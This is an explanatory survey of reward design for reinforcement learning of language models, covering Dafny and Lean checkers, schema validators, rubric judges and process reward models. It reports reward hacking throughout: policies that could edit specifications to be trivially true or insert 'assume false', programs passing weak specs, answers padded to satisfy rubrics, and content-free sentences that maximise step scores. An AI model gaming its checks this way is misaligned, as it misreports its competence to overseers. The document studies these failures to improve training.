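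The checker compiles a program and runs it on tests that the policy has not seen. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how to create such tests for contest problems whose official tests are secret. DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate inputs, including very large ones meant to make slow solutions time out. It then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. This is a sensible way to start, but the tests may miss errors that people have not already made.

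A proof assistant such as Lean needs no sample inputs, and it accepts or rejects a proof as a whole. It can check proofs too long for human raters to compare by reading. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reportedly describes a 17-million-line Lean proof of that famous conjecture about prime numbers, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, but this claim has not been confirmed here. Several systems have trained on the results of Lean's checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, traces this approach back to DeepSeek-Prover and to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

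Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes down what must be true before a method runs and what must be true afterwards, and an automated solver tries to prove that the code always meets the second condition when the first holds. A proof has to cover every input, including 2, which the faulty Fibonacci function treats like 0 and 1. Tests can miss that error.

To verify a loop, the solver needs the program to state an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. For a method that finds the largest number in an array, the specification might require that the result occurs in the array and that no element exceeds it. The invariant is then that the current candidate occurs among the elements read so far and that none of them exceeds it. If the policy writes too weak an invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is right. Unlike a test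 suite, this check therefore tends to err by rejecting correct code.

Dafny proves only that the code meets the specification in the file. A policy that could edit the file might replace the specification with one that is always true, or insert the command "assume false", which makes anything after it provable. Tan therefore compared the specification with the original after every attempt and gave no reward if it had changed or if the program contained such a command.

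A schema validator first parses the text as JSON, a common format for records with named fields, and then checks that the required fields are present and hold the right kind of data. One misplaced backslash can make the whole record unreadable. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li et al., 2025) also checked special formats, such as encoded strings, by adding exact patterns to the schema. To catch a value that is well formed but wrong, the developer needs a reference record. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma et al., 2025) had one for every image from which its model was to extract data, so it could compare the two records field by field.

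### Partial credit for a weak policy

An all-or-nothing reward suits outputs that one error can ruin, but a weak policy may learn nothing from it, because a group in which every attempt fails carries no signal. Tan gives the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure, if each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p:

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% when p is one half, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore learns from fewer than one group in a hundred, although the developer pays to generate and check them all. The usual remedy is to reward progress, so that a program can earn something at each stage, when it parses, compiles, passes tests, and finally comes with a proof. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does the same for legal answers in JSON.

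| Work | Output | Lowest reward | Partial reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Dafny program | 0 if it does not build or breaks the rules | 0.1 if it builds but does not verify | 1 if it verifies |
| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* | Legal answer in JSON | 0 if it is not valid JSON | 0.5 if required fields are missing or of the wrong type | 1 if it satisfies the schema |
| Lu and colleagues | Record for a given schema | 0 if nothing is correct | The share of the text that is correct | 1 if all of it is correct |
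| Feng and colleagues | Record extracted from an image | −0.1 if it is not valid JSON | The squared share of matching fields, times 0.8 if the schema is broken | 1 if every field matches and the schema holds |

The size of the 0.1 credit hardly matters at the start, because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight Dafny programs build and none verifies, each program that builds gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77, exactly as if building had earned the full point. If one of the other five verifies, its advantage is +2.62, and the three that only build drop to −0.20. In this example, the partial credit guides the policy until it produces a first success and has much less influence after that.

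A first success can still be too hard for the policy to reach. A policy that never succeeds keeps receiving a strong reward for code that compiles, and may settle into writing code that compiles but proves nothing. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* guards against this by switching off the auxiliary rewards before the last phase of training, which uses only the primary reward.

The reason partial credit should help is clearer than how much it helps. Lu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that satisfied 28.5% of their schemas before training. After 10,000 samples, an all-or-nothing check had raised this to 31.2%, and a check that gave partial credit had raised it to 35.6%. The model reached 44.9% when it could write comments about the structure before filling in each part of the record. On this evidence, letting the model work out the structure helped more than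 giving it partial credit.

### What a Dafny policy learned

Tan's main experiment is a useful test of the approach because it combines a strict checker with a weak policy. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 programming tasks without a KL penalty and used another 265 tasks for validation. Each task came with a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. Mean validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500 while training reward climbed to 0.752, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

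He says that the rise to 0.581 does not by itself establish better verification ability. One reason is that the mean combines full credit for programs that verify with 0.1 for programs that only build. This partial credit explains little of the final figure, because even if every program that failed to verify had earned it, at least 53% of the programs must have verified for the mean to reach 0.581. The more serious reason is what many of those programs may have been verified against.

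Tan examined five validation tasks. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 earned the full reward. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy's program called it. Dafny was right to accept both programs, since each met its specification, but neither showed that the policy could solve the intended problem. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise came from such programs.

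He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a larger collection, and kept the 1,149 of 2,334 tasks whose specifications it judged reasonably faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. On these, the 7B model's validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training, a level that partial credit alone could produce. Cleaner specifications made the reward a more accurate measure of correctness, but the policy earned it so rarely that it struggled to learn.

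In a third, more successful run, Tan used a 30B model, allowed four attempts per task and showed the model Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of validation tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. As Tan notes, he changed the model, the reward and the number of attempts together, so a comparison with the 7B run cannot isolate the effect of the error messages. In the validation attempts he logged, 97% of the successes came on the first try, which suggests that the model got better at writing Dafny rather than at repairing it. Still, because the tasks were filtered, the rise within this run is much better evidence of a real gain than the first run's headline figure.

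Tan concludes that RLVR removes the learned reward model but "moves reward design into the formal artifact", the specification. Advocates can accept this and still prefer RLVR, because a weak specification is a few lines of text that somebody can read and correct before training starts. Bias in a reward model is spread over billions of parameters, and developers often discover it only after the policy has exploited it.

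### Training models to follow a schema

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 was weak at structured output, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because a suitable training environment is not hard to build. The study by Lu and colleagues supports that view. They gathered about 40,000 schemas from public collections and held back 3,746 for testing. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B produced a correct record for 36.5% of the test tasks. Supervised training, in which the model imitates example records, raised this to 60.6%, close to the 61.1% of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Reinforcement learning with the validator raised it to 79.7%.

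Reinforcement learning had a particular advantage here because Lu and colleagues could not find or generate enough valid records with complex schemas for a model to imitate. A validator needs only the schema. But the comparison does not show whether programs work better than learned scores, because the training added the validator's signal to that of a reward model, which the researchers kept updating alongside the policy.

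Feng and colleagues, at Apple, are less encouraging. They trained a 3B model to extract records from images such as menus, receipts and charts, using the reward in the table above, and compared it with supervised training on the same 14,000 examples:

| Training | Records that satisfy the schema | Fields that match the reference | Records that match in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
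| Reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised training | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |

Reinforcement learning taught the model a lot about form but very little about content. It isn't clear that the reward caused this, since most of it depended on matching fields. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model had reached the limit of what it could learn from its own attempts, whereas the supervised examples came from much stronger models. This is consistent with the difficulty of learning from rare successes, since a check can pick out a good attempt only if the policy makes one. The full-match figures also somewhat understate every model's performance, because the comparison rejects some correct answers that are worded differently.

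Training may be unnecessary if only the form of the output matters. Some providers constrain the model as it writes so that its output is almost always a valid record. In the same study, this raised GPT-4o's share of valid records from 92.4% to 99.7%, but its share of matching fields fell from 63.0% to 60.5%. Simple schemas also leave little room for improvement. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that an open 8B model already satisfied 88% to 96% of them on existing tests, and nearly all after reinforcement learning. A schema reward is therefore most useful for complicated schemas, and it helps with content only when there is a reference to compare the output with.

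### Tasks without a check

Advocates concede that these rewards suit a minority of tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is difficult to determine, and trained only on problems with a short final answer. It did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt takes too long, and reports no great improvement there as a result.

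Formal languages could in principle extend what can be checked, but someone has to translate the task into one first. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a frontier result in mathematics, in which a team of experts took a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean, before proving it. Few software projects have a specification of that quality, and it is hard to imagine one for a good summary or sound advice.

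Verifiable rewards may also have drawbacks on tasks where answers can be checked. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, accepts that they are effective for such tasks but lists side effects that can accompany the gains. Models may decline to answer less often when they do not know the answer, misjudge their own confidence, and follow instructions less faithfully. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, admitting ignorance never scores higher than guessing.

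For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling further as an open problem and expresses hope that someone will build a robust reward model to solve it.

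## The case for judges that reason and follow written criteria

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks a program cannot easily check, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models, the standard kind that outputs only one number for an answer. The company replaced them with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before its verdict, and trained on data that came with written criteria.

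The argument for these judges is that RLHF goes wrong because it uses a single opaque score, not because it relies on learned judgment. A scalar reward model has to find any error in a proof, weigh it against the rest of the answer and turn the result into a number, all without being able to work through the steps. A language model that can reason before answering a question can also reason before grading an answer. If it grades against written criteria, developers can read and correct them.

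According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also describe rubric-like criteria, though companies often document these practices only partially. This adoption suggests that such judges are useful, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

### How a written judgment becomes a reward

A generative reward model keeps the layer that picks the next word, which engineers remove to build a scalar reward model. Given a prompt, one or more answers and grading instructions, it reasons in text and then gives a verdict such as "A" or a score from 1 to 10. If the developer also supplies a reference answer, the judge can compare the answer with the reference instead of working out for itself whether the answer is right.

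Developers at first prompted existing models to act as judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how they then trained judges on examples and preferences, and more recently through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the judge when its verdict matches a label. If that label is a human preference, the judge also learns the raters' mistakes.

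A generative judge can also use extra computation. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge can reason differently on each run, and a developer can combine the verdicts, perhaps adding runs only when the first few verdicts disagree.

However, GRPO needs a number for each answer, and many of these judges only compare two answers. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to use the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "A", or its logarithm, as the reward for answer A. This works badly when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and carries little information about how much better one answer is.

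In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but most of that lead disappeared when they used its probabilities as rewards in reinforcement learning. They then had the generative model compare the policy's answers with one another and rewarded each answer for the number of comparisons it won. If four answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Replacing the probability-based reward with this one raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 52.9% to 57.3%.

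Counting wins makes better use of the judge's comparisons, but the best of several wrong answers still gets a positive advantage, as it does with scalar scores.

### DeepSeek-GRM and a scalar model on the same base

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. It writes principles for each question, criticises the answers against them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between pairs. They trained it with GRPO. When there were several answers to judge, the reward was +1 if the best one got the highest score and −1 otherwise. To use more computation, they ran the judge up to 32 times and added up the scores. They also trained a scalar model to predict which runs had judged correctly, and kept the half it rated highest.

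For comparison, they trained a scalar reward model from the same 27B base model with all the compatible training data. The figures are the percentages of cases in which each judge picked the best answer:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
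| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The generative judge scores higher than the scalar model on average, and its lead grows with more computation. But on PPE Correctness, the test closest to verification, the scalar model scores 7 points higher than a single run of the judge and 3.5 points higher than the filtered 32 runs. Reasoning helped this judge least on the kind of task where advocates would expect the largest benefit. The judge's 2024 base model may be the reason, since the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro beat leading scalar models on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2.

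The written principles account for part of the gain, since the average fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. Their quality matters too. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It scored 77.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts.

These tests all involve picking the best of several finished answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges to train policies for creative writing, comparing judges that reason with judges that output only "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, but the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one case, the reasoning judge's policy rose to an Elo rating of 803 and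 then fell to 501, while the answer-only judge's policy peaked at 961.

This result is a good reason not to assume that a judge that ranks better will also train better policies, but it is weaker evidence against reasoning itself. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently. The reference judge that rated the policies was also an answer-only model, so it may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. A follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Stories also have no single step that invalidates the whole if it is wrong, so the reasoning had no such error to find.

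### From a list of criteria to a number

A rubric reward fixes what the judge must look for before it reads the answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations. Training can require tens of thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write the criteria instead. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or not met, sometimes with a short explanation.

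Each criterion has a weight. A positive weight rewards something the answer should do, and a negative weight penalises a fault. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the formula that HealthBench uses:

reward = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Suppose a model has to turn a scanned invoice into a data record, and the rubric has three criteria:

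- +5 if the total equals the sum of the items
- +3 if the date has the required format
- −4 if the record contains an item that is not on the invoice

A record with a consistent total, a badly formatted date and an invented item meets the first and third criteria, so its reward is (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Without the invented item, the reward would be 5/8 = 0.625. A record that meets both positive criteria and has no invented item gets 1, and one that meets only the third criterion gets −0.5.

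*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives credit for avoiding faults and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same record would then get 5/12, or about 0.42. The two formulas are equivalent under GRPO because, for a given rubric, the rewards differ only by a constant scale and offset, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation.

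RLVR is the special case of rubric-based rewards with a single criterion and a program as the judge (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*). Rubrics extend RLVR to tasks where correctness has several parts and a program can check only some or none of them.

### What criteria add to a judge

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a judge gives a better reward with a rubric than without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the criteria from reference answers and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA result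 is important because HealthBench also grades by rubric, so a policy trained on rubrics might do well there just by learning what rubrics tend to reward.

A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, separates the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answer:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
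| 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing the reference. Turning the reference into criteria worked best. This supports the case for written criteria, but much of the benefit depends on already having a good answer. The study did not compare these judges with a scalar reward model, so although it shows that criteria improve a judge, it doesn't show whether they beat standard RLHF.

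The weighted sum mattered less than one might expect. In the most successful version overall, the judge read all the criteria and chose a single rating from 1 to 10 without using the formula. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at writing pitfalls because it requires predicting the errors a policy will make.

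A weighted sum can also give a wrong answer a high score. One of their science questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria in its rubric requires the correct choice, ethanol. With the weights used in training, an answer that chose benzene but got credit for the other six would earn 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%.

### Checklists compared with reward models

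Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison with scalar reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To write each checklist, they generated answers of varying quality to an instruction and had a 72B model list the ways an answer could fail. Each item is a yes-or-no question about one thing, with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored each answer on each item 25 times, and they averaged the scores. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, they included its result in the average.

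They used the weighted totals to decide which of two answers was better, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For the baselines, they kept the training method and changed only what chose the better answer. Skywork-27B and ArmoRM are scalar reward models, and the judge without a checklist is the same 72B model:

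| Test | Before training | Skywork-27B | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| IFEval, all programmed checks passed | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
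| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best when an answer had to satisfy explicit requirements, and Skywork did best on general chat, where taste matters more. Checklists barely improved the policy on IFEval, but both reward models made it worse. Both reward models also scored higher than checklists in most categories of the original RewardBench, another case where a better ranking score did not predict better training.

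The FollowBench result comes mostly from the criteria. Without the programs, the checklist judge reached 73.8, compared with 70.3 for the same judge without a checklist. The programs added 1.5 points. Training a small model this way took a lot of compute, since the grading ran for about four days on eight high-end GPUs and used a judge ten times the size of the policy.

### Why separate criteria suit structured outputs

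Separate criteria make the judge assess each part of a structured output instead of judging the output as a whole. They also let a developer choose the best check for each part. For the invoice, a program can check the date format and whether the items add up to the total, while a language model checks whether the supplier's name matches the scan.

Criteria can cover reasoning as well as the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

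But in a weighted average, a single fatal flaw lowers the reward only slightly, by 5% if a record has 20 equally important criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item on its checklist, yet their reward averages the scores for the items. A developer who needs valid records could give no reward when a record fails an essential criterion, and use the average only to compare records that pass. That brings back the difficulty of learning from rare successes, so partial credit may still be useful early in training.

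### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric is still an imperfect reward, and Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in their first experiments. Some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

To study the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of models from three families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but did not affect training.

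This design separates two ways a rubric reward can fail. First, the verifier may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, which shows up as disagreement with the panel when both apply the same rubric. Second, the rubric may omit something important. To detect omissions, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

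For verifier errors, they looked at criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. For omissions, the table gives the change in overall quality on a seven-point scale when the judge had no rubric:

| Domain and training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
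|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

With the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score also stopped improving, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipping to 0.277. This was still better than its starting score, but training went on too long. The policy trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Larger policies, with 14B and 32B parameters, exploited the weaker verifier at a similar rate.

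The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to recommend a lower dose and explain why, a verifier might pass an answer that only recommends the dose. Splitting such criteria in two, as the checklist method tries to do, should prevent some of these errors. It wouldn't help with verifiers that mistake a related claim for the right one, or with judges that pass answers with no content.

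The stronger verifier made about one seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Some of those may not be errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So when it and the panel disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, although requiring all three panel judges to reject a credit makes the measure more cautious. A verifier that agrees more closely with a reference panel also won't necessarily train a better policy, since Plesner and colleagues found that cheap verifiers can train policies nearly as well as expensive ones.

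### What the rubrics left out

Better verification did not solve the problem of omissions. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

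Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric lists, and any false claims it adds lower its score very little. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding problems, and when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This smaller drop fits their explanation, but they did not test it by retraining a policy with different weights.

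The size of the decline is also open to question. The judges without a rubric were told to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. In effect, they had their own criteria, which penalised what the training rubrics had ignored. The same policy had improved by almost half on the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. No doctors compared the answers directly, so it isn't clear whether patients or clinicians would agree with the judges or with the HealthBench result. The loss of factual accuracy is harder to dismiss, because more false claims make a medical answer worse, and the rubric should have penalised them.

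Omissions from the criteria may be easier to prevent for structured outputs. A schema can forbid any field it does not name, whereas nobody can list every way that medical advice might mislead. The values in the permitted fields are still a problem, because a rubric that rewards filling them in also rewards guessing.

### Revising the criteria

Advocates can reply that developers can revise a faulty rubric. In some methods, a model compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy starts to pad its answers, the next version of the rubric can penalise padding. Developers then don't have to predict the policy's errors in advance, which Gunjal and colleagues found difficult. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training and adding more negative criteria as next steps, but tested neither.

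Some evidence suggests that revising rubrics helps. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained researches each question and writes its own rubric over several rounds, and the third round gave the best overall performance. But higher benchmark scores do not show that the model exploited its rubrics less.

Other researchers repair the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects that a policy could exploit, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves each rubric by comparing answers and then leaves it fixed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric the policy trains against keeps changing. To study such remedies, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge, which lets them see when a policy begins to exploit one (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting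 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

Another option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without paying for a panel. The likelihood measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

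Correctness is the hardest omission to fix. Some of the medical rubrics already included a criterion that the answer contain no incorrect statements, and a developer could give it much more weight. But to mark that criterion, the judge has to identify which statements are false, and adding the criterion to a rubric does not give it that ability.

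## The case for training a verifier and checking its verdicts

A model that cannot tell which statements in an answer are false can learn to do so. Developers can give it solutions that someone has marked right or wrong and reward it for reaching the same verdicts. Advocates treat verification as a separate skill, which a model doesn't acquire just by getting better at solving problems. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. When a 4B model was trained to solve 19,200 mathematics problems, the share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly stayed at 48%. Training the same model to label steps raised the share to 75%.

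A trained verifier avoids the main fault of preference scores only if its labels depend on whether a solution is correct rather than whether it looks correct. Labels can come from experts, answer keys, proof checkers or other models, so the case for each method depends largely on which source it uses.

### Labels for every step

The best-known early verifier of this kind is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had contractors label each step of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers prioritised solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

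The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so unlike an average, it falls close to zero after a single fatal error.

Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two models were trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where only the labels differed.

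These labels come from people, as preferences do, but the contractors judged whether a single step was right, which is much easier than checking a whole solution. However, the experiment did not include reinforcement learning. It only chose among finished solutions, which optimizes the score much less strongly than training a policy to raise it.

### Why step scores failed as training rewards

Reinforcement learning methods usually add up the rewards that follow each action. Suppose a policy writes five harmless introductory steps that score 0.5 each and never solves the problem. Its total of 2.5 beats the 2.4 earned by a correct three-step solution that scores 0.8 per step.

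In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with a process reward model trained on Lightman's labels. The policy learned to write preliminary thoughts and leave out the solution. They then scored each solution by its worst step, which in the example gives 0.5 to the introduction and 0.8 to the solution. Training with summed scores had collapsed almost at once, but training with worst-step scores matched the results of training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The policy still found exploits, such as putting everything into a single step. Their best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from adding 10% verifiable rewards to the step scores.

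Scoring an answer by its worst step doesn't help if the answer has no content. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B policy on AIME problems against two published process reward models. For Qwen's model, they used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with a sentence that contains no mistake, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

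With the other model, from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

A 1.5B model solves almost no AIME problems before training, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and even a perfect reward might have left its accuracy low. The experiment is good evidence that step scores can rise without any progress, but weaker evidence about how they would affect a policy that could already solve some of the problems.

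In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had more success with a stronger policy. They had a 32B model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step, without answer keys or human labels. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled, the majority verdicts matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. They used the majority verdicts to train a process reward model that explains its verdict on each step, then used that model to train a 7B policy. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for the same policy trained with an answer key.

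The reward in that experiment was the model's overall verdict on the solution, so the policy couldn't gain by adding steps. The reward also required a single final answer with nothing after it, which ruled out some obvious tricks. The lead over the answer key is modest, and on AIME 2024 it is one problem out of 30. The labels came only from agreement among a model's own checks, so any mistake that most of the checks share becomes a label.

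### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented flaw

In DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues gave two reasons for training a verifier. The first is that invalid reasoning can produce a correct final answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, and grading against an answer key would give this full marks. The second is that many proof problems have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues also observed that models trained on final answers often declare wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

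The verifier's training data started from 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek model wrote and refined proofs for them, and mathematical experts marked a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier was then trained by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and give it the same mark as the expert.

A verifier rewarded only for matching an expert's score can still report errors that don't exist. If the expert gives a proof 0 because its induction step fails, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if it instead flags a correct line of algebra.

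Shao's team therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the stated flaws exist and whether they justify the mark. The verifier's reward became a product:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

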